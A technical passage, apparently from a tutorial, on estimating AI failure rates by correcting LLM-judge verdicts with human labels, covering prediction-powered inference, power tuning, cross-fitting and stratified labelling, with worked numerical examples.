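The raw verdicts make the estimate more precise only if twice their covariance with the labels exceeds their own variance. Here their variance is 0.0798, because the judge flags 8.75% of outputs when only 5% are failures. Their covariance with the labels is 0.0356, so using them removes only 0.0713 of variance and makes the estimate less precise.

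For a yes-or-no verdict, the ratio Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ) is the share of failures among flagged outputs minus the share among passed ones, which is 45.7% − 1.1% = 44.6% in the example. Raw verdicts improve on human labels alone only when this difference is above 50%, and a judge with many false alarms can easily fall below that.

### Tuning the weight of the verdict

The remedy is to give the verdict less weight. If the prediction is λŶ for some number λ, the residual variance becomes

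Var(Y − λŶ) = Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, Ŷ) + λ² Var(Ŷ).

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ), the slope of a linear regression of the label on the verdict. At that point the residual variance is Var(Y)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. The estimator can then be written as

θ̂ = (average label) + λ × (flag rate among all outputs − flag rate among labelled outputs).

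With λ = 0 the estimator does not use the judge, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. *PPI++* introduced this tuning as "power tuning". The weight in *PPI++* is slightly smaller, 0.425 instead of 0.446 in the example, because *PPI++* compares the labelled outputs with the unlabelled ones instead of with all outputs. The two versions give the same estimate.

In the example ρ² is 0.335, and tuning has the following effect:

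| Predictions | Residual variance | Standard error | Worth this many human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0475 | 0.97 points | 500 |
| Raw verdict | 0.0561 | 1.06 points | 427 |
| Verdict × 0.446 | 0.0316 | 0.80 points | 734 |
| Perfect predictions | 0 | 0.21 points | 10,500 |

If the judge caught 20 failures in the earlier draw of 500 labels, which had 24 false alarms and 5 misses, the estimate from raw verdicts is 4.95%, with an interval from 2.9% to 7.0%. The tuned estimate uses the slope in this sample, which is 20/44 − 5/456 = 0.444. The judge flagged 8.80% of the labelled outputs and 8.75% of all outputs, so the tuned estimate is 5% − 0.444 × 0.05 points = 4.98%, with an interval from 3.4% to 6.6%. Chen and colleagues compute their intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0 and 1. Computed that way, the interval for the tuned estimate runs from 3.6% to 6.8%.

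The correction in this draw is tiny because the labelled sample happened to contain almost the right share of flagged outputs. The gain in precision comes from draws where that share is further off. If a sample contains 60 flagged outputs instead of 44, it probably also contains too many failures, so the estimator lowers the estimated failure rate.

### The best predictor and the efficiency bound

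Scaling the verdict is only one way to turn it into a prediction, so a better one might exist. For outputs with features X, the expected squared residual is

E[ (Y − f)² | X ] = Var(Y | X) + (m(X) − f(X))²,

where m(X) is the true share of failures among such outputs. No prediction can change Var(Y | X), which comes from failures and non-failures that look alike to the evaluator. The other part is zero when f = m. The best predictor is therefore the regression of the human label on everything the evaluator knows about the output, and if the evaluator knows only the verdict, it is the regression on the verdict.

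A yes-or-no verdict Ŷ has only two values, so m can always be written as a linear function of it. In the example, m is 0.011 for a passed output and 0.457 for a flagged one, so m = 0.011 + 0.446Ŷ. When the number of labels is fixed, the constant cancels and leaves 0.446Ŷ, which is the tuned prediction. Chen and colleagues prove that, for binary verdicts, optimally tuned PPI++ and the full regression are equivalent in large samples.

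They also show that no other method does better without further assumptions, using what statisticians call an influence function. In large samples, the error of a well-behaved estimator is approximately an average over outputs, and the influence function gives each output's share of it. Dividing the variance of the influence function by N gives the variance of the estimator. The efficient influence function is the one with the smallest variance, and here it is

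φ = m(X) − θ + (R/π)(Y − m(X)).

This is an output's contribution to the doubly robust formula with f = m, minus the target. The doubly robust estimator with the right predictions therefore reaches the efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any regular estimator can have in large samples:

(1/N) [ Var(Y) + E( (1/π − 1) Var(Y | X) ) ].

In the example, this corresponds to the 0.80 points in the table. To get below it without more labels, the evaluator needs new information about the outputs, such as a better judge or features that help separate real failures from false alarms. Combining the same verdicts and labels in a different way will not get below it. For instance, correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a higher variance than even plain PPI in their analysis.

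Tuning and regression are no longer equivalent when the judge gives more than two distinct scores. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that rates outputs 1, 2 or 3, where the true average quality was 1 for the lowest rating, 2 for the middle one and between 3 and 9 for the highest. When the top value was 3, a straight line fitted and all corrected estimators had equally wide intervals. As it rose, PPI++ gave wider intervals than methods that estimated a separate average for each rating. All the estimators kept their coverage, so using the wrong shape of prediction reduced precision without making the intervals invalid.

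### What makes a judge useful

For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² is the product of two differences:

ρ² = (failure share among flagged − failure share among passed) × (flag rate among failures − flag rate among non-failures).

In the example this is 0.446 × 0.75 = 0.335. The judge saves many labels only if both differences are large. The flag-rate difference depends mostly on the judge's sensitivity, but when failures are uncommon, the share of flags that are correct is usually lower than the sensitivity.

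A less sensitive judge can therefore give a more precise estimate. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 60% and raises its specificity from 95% to 99%. The judge misses twice as many failures, but ρ² rises to 0.44, and the 500 labels give the same precision as 855 labels without a judge, up from 734. Someone using the judge to find or block failures might still prefer the looser threshold.

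The same judge improves precision less on a safer model. With sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 95%, ρ² is 0.56 when 20% of outputs are failures, 0.33 at 5%, and 0.10 at 1%, because a larger share of the judge's flags are false alarms when failures are rarer.

Neither agreement nor bias is a good guide to ρ². A judge that never flags anything has 95% agreement in the example but saves no labels, because a constant has no correlation with anything. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the commonly reported agreement rate puts no meaningful limit on either the judge's bias or the possible savings. A judge whose scores are all too high by the same large amount is very biased but as useful as an unbiased one, because the correction removes the constant error.

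### How many labels a study needs

Kim turns the variance formula into a sample-size calculation. The evaluator first works out n*, the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge. Setting the variance of the doubly robust estimate equal to Var(Y)/n* and solving for n gives

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² n*/N),

where ρ is now the correlation between the human label and the best prediction of it. As N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and n falls towards n*(1 − ρ²). Scoring more outputs cannot take it any lower. In Kim's main case, an evaluator needs the precision of n* = 200 labels and has a judge with ρ² = 0.7. With 2,000 judged outputs, 65 human labels are enough. With 400 judged outputs the formula gives 93, and with an unlimited number it gives 60.

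When the judge is weak, judging more outputs saves few labels. For n* = 100, Kim finds that doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the labels needed from 95 to 92 when ρ² = 0.1, and from 33 to 25 when ρ² = 0.8. In the running example, matching the precision of 500 plain labels takes about 338 labels with the 10,500 judged outputs. The floor is 333, so judging more outputs would save at most about five labels. Halving the standard error to 0.49 points would still take about 1,420 labels.

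Kim takes the value of ρ² for this calculation from a pilot study, and pilots are usually small. If 50 pilot outputs give ρ² = 0.7, the usual 95% interval for normally distributed scores runs from about 0.53 to 0.82. If the true value is 0.5, the 65 labels would be worth only 126 plain ones instead of the planned 200. An evaluator can avoid this shortfall by planning with a value near the lower end of the interval, or by labelling in stages. If the planning value was too high, the final interval is still valid in large samples but wider than the evaluator wanted.

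### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

Kim's 0.7 is an assumption, and judges may not always reach it. Dorner and colleagues address the case that matters most for new models, where the model under evaluation may be better than its judge. They prove that if the judge performs worse at its task than the evaluated model, even the best debiasing method saves at most half of the human labels, no matter how many outputs the judge scores.

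The product formula for ρ² gives a short way to see why. Suppose the judge's verdict is wrong at least as often as the model fails. Its wrong verdicts are false alarms and misses, and the model's failures are those that the judge catches and those that it misses. Subtracting the misses from both leaves at least as many false alarms as catches, so at most half of the flags are right. The difference in failure shares is then at most one half and the difference in flag rates is at most one, so ρ² cannot exceed one half. (This leaves out judges that do worse than chance, whose verdicts an evaluator could simply reverse.)

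When a weak judge marks a multiple-choice test by comparing the model's answers with its own, it can be somewhat more accurate at marking the test than at taking it. If the judge and the model give different wrong answers, the judge still correctly marks the model wrong. The argument above depends on how often the judge's verdicts are wrong.

This makes the limit more relevant to safety evaluations than the paper's title suggests. The limit applies whenever wrong verdicts are at least as common as failures, even if the judge could itself resist jailbreaks or write a better answer than the model. It applies in the running example, where the judge errs on 5.75% of outputs and the model fails on 5%, and the actual gain is a factor of 1.47. It also applies to a judge that is right on 99% of outputs once the failure rate drops to 1%. The same argument works for successes, so it covers capability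 tests that a model rarely passes.

The theorem assumes that the human and judge scores are both yes-or-no and that the human labels are a simple random sample. For judges that give numerical scores, Dorner and colleagues prove only a slightly weaker version. An evaluator can avoid the limit by finding better predictors or by labelling some kinds of output more often than others.

### Measured savings

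Dorner and colleagues also measured savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations that people have rated. Savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

More recent data on human preferences suggest even smaller gains. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, to estimate how often Claude Opus 4 beat three competitors. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and kept the human votes for a random 10% of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. The sensitivities and specificities they report imply values of ρ² between about 0.02 and 0.22. Tuning narrowed the 90% intervals, which were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with plain PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. But the textbook formula gives a width of only 0.23 to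 0.26 for the same 41 to 49 human votes without a judge, so these judges probably saved no labels.

These results don't conflict with the limit, which is an upper bound. When about half of all outputs are successes, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs an accuracy of 85% to halve the number of labels needed. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a judge may never reach that accuracy on preference data. Judging whether an answer contains a working exploit may be easier.

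For comparisons between two systems, the judge must predict the difference between their human scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied this case in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using six machine-translation datasets, each with human scores for more than a thousand inputs and at least eleven systems. The share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A metric can therefore do well on single systems by recognising which texts are hard to translate, but save few labels in a comparison, because that difficulty affects both systems' scores and cancels out in the difference.

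Gao and colleagues repeatedly hid most of the human scores and kept between 20 and 200. Combining these with automatic scores for 800 further inputs gave narrower intervals than the human scores alone. The learned metric MetricX narrowed them much more than BLEU did, an older metric based on word overlap. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, covered the true difference about 30% of the time. Correcting GEMBA with human scores brought coverage close to 95%.

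They also found that using different inputs for each system, rather than the same inputs for both, raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model should therefore have people label both versions' responses to the same prompts.

The largest reported gain comes from Zhang and colleagues, but it required more than a judge score. They estimated how the accuracy of three models varies with features such as question difficulty or length, on eight benchmarks with 500 items each. Claude Opus 4.6 judged Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B. The estimator could use six signals, including judge scores, comparisons with other models' answers, the model's own stated confidence and the disagreement between judge prompts. Averaged over all settings, the mean squared error was 5.5 times smaller than with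 the labels alone. With the judge score as the only signal, it was 1.05 times smaller.

The factor of 5.5 is larger than the savings an evaluator could expect on an overall failure rate, for three reasons. First, the judge was probably much stronger than the models it judged, so the limit of two does not apply. Second, the factor depends on letting the weights of the signals vary with difficulty or length. With one set of weights for the whole benchmark, which is closer to estimating an overall rate, the gain was 1.57. Third, the target was the result on those particular 500 items. For a wider population, even perfect predictions would make 200 labels among 500 items worth at most 500 labels, a factor of 2.5.

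On this evidence, an evaluator with a single judge can expect to save well under half of the labels, and would need to show any higher saving on the outputs being evaluated. None of these savings come from safety evaluations. For those, Mu's test of the JailbreakBench evaluator gives a rough idea, since its implied error counts give ρ² = 0.37. The saving would be smaller on a better-defended model, which would fail less often than the 22% in that set.

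### What it costs to estimate the weight

The calculations so far use the best weight λ, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same scarce labels. *PPI++* claims that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". That claim rests on a large-sample result, whereas a judge is most valuable when labels are few. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact error in small samples, assuming a practically unlimited supply of judged outputs.

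For normally distributed scores, tuning the weight on the judge's scores improves on the n human labels alone only if the absolute correlation between judge and human scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.045 with 500. If the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human scores, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight will differ from zero by chance. This error multiplies the mean squared error by 1 + 1/(n − 1), an increase of about 5% with 20 labels and 0.2% with 500. Mani and colleagues find similar behaviour for yes-or-no labels.

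The loss is small because an error in the weight λ moves the estimate only by that error times the difference between the flag rates of the labelled outputs and of all outputs. In the running example, the estimated weight is typically off by about 0.08 and the two flag rates differ by about 1.2 points, so the estimate typically moves by 0.09 points, which is small compared with the standard error of 0.80 points. With 50 labels instead of 500, the error in λ and the difference in flag rates would each be about three times as large, and their product about ten times as large. Only two or three of the labelled outputs would be failures.

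Mani and colleagues identify a more serious problem with the interval. The evaluator picks the weight that minimizes the sample variance of the residuals, then uses that same variance to compute the standard error. This tends to make the standard error too small and the interval too narrow. Outside the normal case, reusing the labels also biases the estimate slightly. Both problems shrink as the number of labels grows.

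One solution is to split the labels in half, estimate the weight on each half, apply it to the other half and average the two results. Each weight then comes from fewer labels, so for normal scores with 20 labels, the threshold for improvement rises from 0.24 to 0.35 and the penalty for a worthless judge rises from 5% to 11%. With hundreds of labels, these increases are negligible and the safer interval justifies them.

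Other teams have observed the same weakness. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with heavy-tailed scores, the standard test for a difference between two systems rejected a true null hypothesis too often when there were few labels. They attribute this partly to unstable estimates of the variance and covariance, and partly to the normal approximation. A permutation test, which compares the observed difference with differences obtained by randomly flipping signs, was more reliable, but it requires symmetrically distributed score differences. The judge-only version of Zhang's estimator, which fits a separate weight for each region of difficulty or length, was about 11% less efficient than human labels alone with 50 labels and 18% more efficient with 200.

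### Combining several judges

An evaluator with two judges can weight each separately, as in a regression with two predictors, and ρ² is then the share of the label's variance that the two judges explain together. Suppose a second judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as the judge in the running example, and its errors are independent of the first judge's among failures and among non-failures. With the best weights, ρ² rises from 0.335 to 0.50, and the 500 labels give the same precision as 957 labels would without a judge.

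Here a weighted sum is no longer the best predictor, even though each verdict is yes-or-no, because the true share of failures does not rise linearly with the number of flags. It is 0.2% when neither judge flags an output, 15% when one does and 93% when both do. A model that predicts all three shares correctly reaches ρ² = 0.63, which gives the 500 labels the precision of 1,236. In practice the gain will be smaller, since judges often miss the same failures. A second judge adds little if, for example, both judges overlook harmful answers that an attack has framed as fiction.

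Better judges also tend to cost more, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide which judge should score which outputs. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present a method, MultiPPI, that uses the costs and the covariances between all the scores to find the combination of judges, sample sizes and weights that gives the estimate the lowest variance. One possible arrangement is a cascade, in which people label a few outputs, an expensive judge scores more of them and a cheap judge scores the most. The human labels are used to correct the expensive judge's scores, which are then used to correct the cheap judge's scores.

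Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI on three tasks with 250 trusted labels each, and it had a lower error than every simpler method at every budget they tried. When they estimated the win rate between two older models on Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro was never the best judge to use alone. It cost more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its verdicts correlated no better with the human votes. MultiPPI relied on Flash at small budgets and used both judges at large ones.

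In the second task, the judge decided whether a solution to a mathematics problem contained an error, and the team stopped the judge's reasoning after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words. Longer reasoning made the verdicts more accurate, which improved the precision of the corrected estimate, but it did not generally make them less biased, so the correction was still needed. At small budgets the shortest reasoning worked best, because the evaluator could run the judge on many more outputs.

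The third task was to check biographies of computer scientists against known facts, using a majority vote of five Gemini 2.5 Pro runs as the "trusted" label. When the judging budget was large, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time, but this did not happen with 1,000 labels. The method has more weights to choose here. It estimates many covariances from the labelled outputs and then reuses those outputs for the final estimate, which again makes the intervals slightly too narrow.

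## Training the prediction model with cross-fitting

Choosing the weight λ already means fitting a small prediction model to the human labels. An evaluator can instead fit a model that also uses each output's topic, length or type of harm. This can help when the judge makes more mistakes on some kinds of output than on others, as FAR.AI's scorers did with biology jailbreaks.

Suppose that in the running example one topic, school chemistry, accounts for 300 of the judge's 499 false alarms but only 20 of the 420 failures it catches. Only 6% of the flags on chemistry answers are correct, compared with 67% of all other flags. A model that uses a separate share for each group raises ρ² from 0.335 to 0.49, and the 500 labels then give the same precision as 934 plain ones instead of 734. But the evaluator has to estimate both shares from the labelled outputs, and only about 15 of those would be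 flagged chemistry answers.

### How reusing labels spoils the interval

As an extreme case, suppose the prediction model stores the 500 labelled outputs with their labels and repeats the judge's raw verdict for everything else. It predicts the labelled outputs perfectly, so all 500 residuals are zero and the correction term is zero too. The estimate is about 8.6%, because 10,000 of the 10,500 predictions are still raw verdicts. Only the Var(Y)/N term remains in the variance formula, which gives a reported standard error of 0.21 points when Var(Y) is taken from the labels. The evaluator would publish an interval from 8.2% to 9.0% when the true rate is 5%.

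Flexible models such as neural networks do this to a lesser degree. They fit some of the chance variation in their training labels, so their residuals are smaller on those labels than on new outputs. Lee and Kim measured the effect in simulations with one feature and a continuous outcome. They labelled 50 of 500 units, fitted a flexible curve to those labels and repeated this 10,000 times. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a wave-like relation between feature and outcome, and the second is for a sloping line with sharp bumps.

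| Method | Typical error | Length of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.58 / 0.23 | 2.30 / 0.88 | 94.7% / 94.2% |
| Same labels for training and correction | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.83 / 0.53 | 57.9% / 41.8% |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 0.56 / 0.51 | 1.97 / 1.77 | 91.7% / 91.3% |

Reusing the labels hardly affected the estimates, which had almost no bias and scattered about as much as the cross-fitted ones. But the intervals were less than half as long as with cross-fitting, because the spread of the residuals was too small. The correction was again exactly zero, which is harmless in itself, because a least-squares curve with a free intercept always makes its own residuals average zero. With 200 labels out of 2,000, coverage rose to 87.1% and 78.6%, compared with 94.0% and 93.4% for cross-fitting.

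Another option is to keep the single fit and correct the variance estimate. Lee and Kim divide the sum of squared residuals by the number of labels minus the effective number of parameters in the curve, and also adjust the variance of the predictions. With 50 labels, coverage was then 90.7% and 91.5%, about as good as with folds. But each type of model needs its own correction, which would be hard to derive for a fine-tuned language model.

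### The procedure

Cross-fitting keeps training and correction apart without giving up any labels:

1. Divide the n labelled outputs at random into K folds of equal size.
2. For each fold, train the prediction model on the labels in the other K − 1 folds.
3. Use that model to predict every output in the held-out fold and every unlabelled output.
4. Subtract each held-out prediction from the human label to get an out-of-fold residual.
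5. Give each unlabelled output the average of its K predictions, so that every output has one prediction.
6. Add the average prediction over all N outputs to the average residual over the n labelled ones.
7. Put the variance of the out-of-fold residuals into the variance formula, and go 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

The model for each fold is trained without that fold's labels, so its average error is the same on the held-out outputs as on the unlabelled ones, apart from chance. The residuals on the held-out outputs can therefore be used to remove this error from the estimate. Zhang and Bradic (2019), in *High-dimensional semi-supervised learning*, proposed a cross-fitted estimator of this kind and showed that it is unbiased even in small samples.

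For a small example, take 50 outputs, of which the judge flagged 15, and ten human labels in two folds. The prediction model is the share of failures among training outputs with the same verdict. The judge passed seven of the ten labelled outputs, and none of the seven is a failure. Both models therefore predict 0 for every passed output, and the residuals there are 0. That leaves the flagged outputs:

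| | Fold A | Fold B | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Human labels | 1 | 1 and 0 | none |
| Prediction for each | 0.5 (learned from B) | 1 (learned from A) | 0.75 (average) |
| Residuals | 0.5 | 0 and −1 | none |

The predictions add up to 0.5 + 2 + 9 = 11.5, or 23% of the 50 outputs. The residuals add up to −0.5, which is −5 points when averaged over the ten labels, so the estimate is 18%. The out-of-fold residuals have a variance of 0.136, and the standard error is 11.8 points. Training the model on all ten labels would lower the residual variance to 0.074 and the reported standard error to 9.6 points. The standard error from the ten labels alone is 12.6 points, so most of the apparent gain in precision from training on all ten would come from reusing the labels.

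The result also depends on the split. If the false alarm had been the only flagged output in fold A, the same ten labels would have given 24% instead of 18%. The average estimate over the three ways of separating one flagged output from the other two is 20%. Differences between splits are much smaller with hundreds of labels and a simple model, but repeating the procedure with several random splits and reporting the average takes little effort. The evaluator should fix the number of repeats in advance, so that nobody can choose splits to get the estimate they prefer.

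### Measured gains

Zrnic and Candès call the procedure cross-prediction. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) point out in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* that statisticians would call it cross-fitted augmented inverse-probability weighting. Zrnic and Candès compared it with using the labels alone, and with the obvious alternative of training the model on 10% to 50% of the labels and using only the rest for the correction.

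They tested cross-prediction on satellite images of the Amazon, census records and pictures of galaxies, using three numbers of labels for each. With the fewest labels (319 for the satellite images, about 38,000 for the census records and 10,000 for the galaxies), the endpoints of the confidence intervals varied 19% to 24% less over 100 repetitions than with the labels alone, and 12% to 24% less than with the one-off split. If the widths of the intervals varied little, the improvement over the labels alone is roughly what 1.5 to 1.7 times as many labels would give. In the census data, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than the labels alone, while the one-off split gave wider ones.

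Cross-prediction did not help when labels were few and hard to predict. In simulations with 100 labels, Zrnic and Candès trained decision trees on features that explained none, half or all of the variation in the outcome. When the features explained all of it, the interval endpoints varied less than a third as much with cross-prediction as with the labels alone. When they explained half, the two methods were about equal. A predictor known in advance would have reduced the endpoints' variation by nearly 30% in that case, so having to learn the predictor from 100 labels cancelled the whole benefit. When the features explained none of the variation in the outcome, the endpoints varied about 30% more with cross-prediction than with the labels alone.

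Lee and Kim's second simulation shows the same problem. For the bumpy line, cross-fitting's typical error was more than twice that of the labels alone with 50 labels, and still slightly larger with 200. It was clearly smaller only with 400 or more labels out of 2,000. These results contradict their conclusion that cross-fitting outperforms the labels alone in every scenario.

None of these tests involved a language-model judge. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audited judges that rate AI performance on occupational tasks and found no gain in precision. Cross-fitted intervals for the mean rating were 2% to 12% wider than intervals from the human ratings alone, and those for the share of outputs rated 7 or higher were 3% to 11% wider. Tuning the weight of the predictions narrowed the intervals slightly, but they were still wider than the human-only ones. The judges predicted human ratings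 no better than a simple model based on the words in each response, which probably explains the result.

### How good the predictions have to be

If the items to label are chosen at random, the cross-fitted estimate can be consistent even when the prediction model is poor. Lee and Kim prove that it converges to the true average as long as the typical prediction error stays bounded. Predictions of a failure rate always meet this condition because they lie between 0 and 1.

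The estimator reaches the efficiency bound if the predictions converge, however slowly, to m(X), the true share of failures among outputs with the same features. Lee and Kim's theorem assumes the same condition to prove the normality that the usual interval relies on, but a weaker condition is enough. Zrnic and Candès prove normality for predictions that are merely stable, which means that models trained on different samples converge to the same predictions as the number of labels grows, even if those predictions are wrong. For instance, a regression that omits the topic of the output converges to the best predictions possible without that feature, and the interval is then valid but wider than necessary. Zrnic and Candès acknowledge that stability is hard to verify for complex models, though coverage was close to the target in their experiments.

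These results apply to large samples, and the coverage of 91% to 92% with 50 labels shows that coverage can fall short of the nominal level in small ones. Lee and Kim also assume that the labelled share stays fixed as the data grow. Zhang and Bradic allow it to shrink towards zero, which is closer to an evaluation where labelling costs much more than judging.

The conditions are this mild because the evaluator knows the labelling probabilities. Compared with perfect knowledge of m, a learned model adds the following error to the estimate:

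(average of f − m over all outputs) − (average of f − m over the labelled outputs).

With out-of-fold predictions, both averages are of the same function over random samples, so they differ only by chance. If the predictions are typically off by 10 points, the difference is about 0.44 points with 500 labels. In the running example, this would raise the standard error from 0.80 to 0.91 points, an increase already included when the standard error is calculated from the out-of-fold residuals. As the predictions improve, however slowly, the extra noise becomes negligible. If the evaluator also has to learn the labelling probabilities, errors in them make the labelled outputs unrepresentative, and the two averages differ by more than chance. The resulting bias is the product of the errors in the two models, and it has to shrink faster than the standard error.

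### Choosing the folds

Five or ten folds are usual. With 500 labels, each model trains on 250 labels if there are two folds and on 450 if there are ten, so more folds give better models but require more training runs. Zrnic and Candès used ten folds for small models and three for a large image network. Using one label per fold is risky in theory, because their stability condition becomes stricter as the number of folds grows.

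Outputs that share a prompt should stay in the same fold. Suppose the evaluator draws 50 prompts and labels all ten responses to each. With five folds and a fully random split, each held-out response has about seven of its nine siblings in the training data. A flexible model can learn which prompts tend to produce failures and predict the held-out responses well. It has no such help with unlabelled responses to other prompts, so the residuals make the model look better than it is. Assigning whole prompts to folds removes this advantage. (The standard error must also allow for the similarity of responses to the same prompt.)

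Rare failures cause a different problem because a random split can leave a training set with none. With 100 labels, five failures and two folds, about one split in eighteen puts all the failures in the same half, and the model trained on the other half predicts zero for everything. A held-out fold with no failures does little damage. A sample of 500 labels with 25 failures averages 2.5 failures per fold when K = 10, and about half of all random splits leave at least one fold with none, but the model for that fold still trains on all 25 failures. Spreading the failures evenly over the folds ensures that every training set contains some. The folds then depend slightly on the labels, so the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, but the bias should be tiny compared with the standard error.

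### Simple calibration or a flexible model

The safest prediction models to train are those that have little to learn from the labels. Van der Laan and van der Laan leave the judge unchanged and use the labels only to calibrate its score, which means converting the score into a predicted failure rate. Linear calibration fits a straight line and is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. Isotonic calibration fits a step function under which an output with a higher harm score never gets a lower predicted failure rate. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that in large samples no other non-decreasing transformation of the score gives a lower variance. Isotonic calibration has no settings to tune. It suits a judge that scores harm from 1 to 10, but adds nothing over linear calibration for a yes-or-no verdict, because a straight line can already fit two values.

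The evaluator should calibrate the score to the label that defines the rate. In the occupational audit, calibrating the ratings to the human mean and then counting those of 7 or higher left a median error of about 11 percentage points in the share of acceptable outputs. Calibrating directly to "acceptable or not" and averaging the resulting probabilities reduced the median error to zero. A constant prediction that did not use the judge's ratings also reduced it to zero, so a correct average is not evidence that the judge is informative.

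Calibration can also follow cross-fitting. *MEC* (Lee and Kim, 2026) first computes out-of-fold predictions, then adjusts the weights of the labelled outputs as little as needed for their weighted average prediction to match the average prediction over all outputs. In large samples this is equivalent to tuning λ on the out-of-fold predictions. Only some rescaled and shifted version of the predictions then has to approach m(X). In simulations with 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled units, plain cross-fitting gave wider intervals than the labels alone for two of the four learning methods, and MEC narrowed them.

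A more flexible model is worth trying when labels are plentiful or the evaluator has informative features. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026), which uses three folds, suggests features that summarise a range of possible answers from the predictor, such as their mean and standard deviation. For a judge, these could come from repeated runs on the same output. The paper also recommends matching the model's complexity to the number of labels. With 25 failures among 500 labels, the data can probably support only a calibrated score and an adjustment for one or two topics.

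### Tuning the judge is training too

An evaluator who never fits a regression can still overfit by adjusting the judge. Suppose someone writes 20 versions of the judge's prompt, all with the error rates of the running example, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the 500 labelled outputs. Each version makes about 29 mistakes on average, but if their mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will make only about 19. The selected version is no better than the others on the remaining 10,000 outputs. Its false alarm rate is lower on the labelled outputs than on the rest, so the correction with raw verdicts is too small and the estimate averages about 6.3% instead of 5%. The reported standard error also falls, from 1.06 to about 0.87 points. Real prompt versions share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but an evaluator may try far more than 20.

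Choosing a threshold for the judge's score also counts as training, as does putting labelled outputs into the judge's prompt as examples or picking the prediction model that gives the narrowest interval. For each fold, the evaluator should make these choices using only the labels in the other folds, apply the result to the held-out fold and the unlabelled outputs, and continue as before. This takes almost no extra computation for a threshold, since the scores already exist, but for a prompt it can mean judging the unlabelled outputs up to K times.

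Splitting the labels into folds doesn't work when a person rewrites the judge's prompt by hand after reading all of them, because the held-out labels can influence the new prompt. A simpler approach is to use, say, 100 labels to develop the judge, freeze its prompt and threshold, and then draw a fresh random sample for the correction. The development labels can't be used in the correction, but the fresh labels can still be used to train a calibration by cross-fitting.

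## Choosing which outputs to label

Cross-fitting makes the residuals smaller by improving the predictions. An evaluator can also gain precision by choosing which outputs to label. The doubly robust estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator knows each output's probability of being labelled and keeps it above zero, so the probability can vary between outputs. FAR.AI's team, for instance, balanced part of its labelled sample by verdict.

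### The best labelling probability

Let r(X) be the typical size of the residual for outputs with features X, meaning the square root of E[(Y − f)² | X], and let c(X) be the cost of labelling one of them. Only one part of the variance formula depends on the labelling probabilities:

E[ r(X)²/π(X) ].

The evaluator wants to make this small while keeping the average labelling cost per output, E[c(X)π(X)], within a budget. Raising π(X) a little reduces the variance term at a rate of r²/π² and costs c. At the best allocation, an extra dollar must buy the same reduction for every kind of output, because otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving money from one kind to another. So r²/(π²c) is constant, which gives

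π(X) ∝ r(X)/√c(X).

If the formula gives some outputs a probability above 1, the evaluator labels all of those outputs and uses the same formula to divide the remaining budget among the others.

People should label more of the outputs whose predictions are likely to be far off. The probability of labelling an output should also fall as the time it takes to label rises, but less than proportionally. If one agent transcript takes four times as long to read as another with the same typical residual, it should be half as likely to be labelled.

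The square root in r also makes labeling rates differ less between outputs. When the prediction is a well-calibrated probability p of failure, r equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for an output with a 50% chance of being a failure and about 0.10 for one with a 1% chance. The evaluator should therefore label the first output only about five times as often as the second.

If all labels cost the same and none of the best sampling probabilities reaches the cap, using those probabilities instead of sampling uniformly reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a fraction Var(r)/E[r²]. This fraction is zero when the residuals are equally large everywhere.

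### Strata with different rates

The simplest way to vary the probabilities is to divide the outputs into groups, called strata, before labelling and draw a set number at random from each. Neyman allocation is the best way to divide the labels among strata when every label costs the same. In the running example, the judge's verdict gives two strata, 919 flagged outputs and 9,581 passed ones. The estimate is the average of the failure rates among labelled outputs in each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of all outputs. The table compares four ways of using 500 labels.

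| Allocation | Flagged outputs labelled | Passed outputs labelled | Standard error | Worth this many plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all | 44 | 456 | 0.80 points | 734 |
| Equal numbers | 250 | 250 | 0.67 points | 1,051 |
| In proportion to r | 157 | 343 | 0.63 points | 1,190 |
| In proportion to the judge's error rate | 413 | 87 | 1.05 points | 432 |

Sampling both strata at the same rate gives the same precision as tuning the weight of the verdict did. The best allocation is much more precise and could match that result with about 304 labels instead of 500. The judge is wrong on 54% of the outputs it flags and 1.1% of those it passes. If an evaluator forgets the square root and labels in proportion to these error rates, the passed outputs get so few labels that the estimate is worse than one that ignores the judge.

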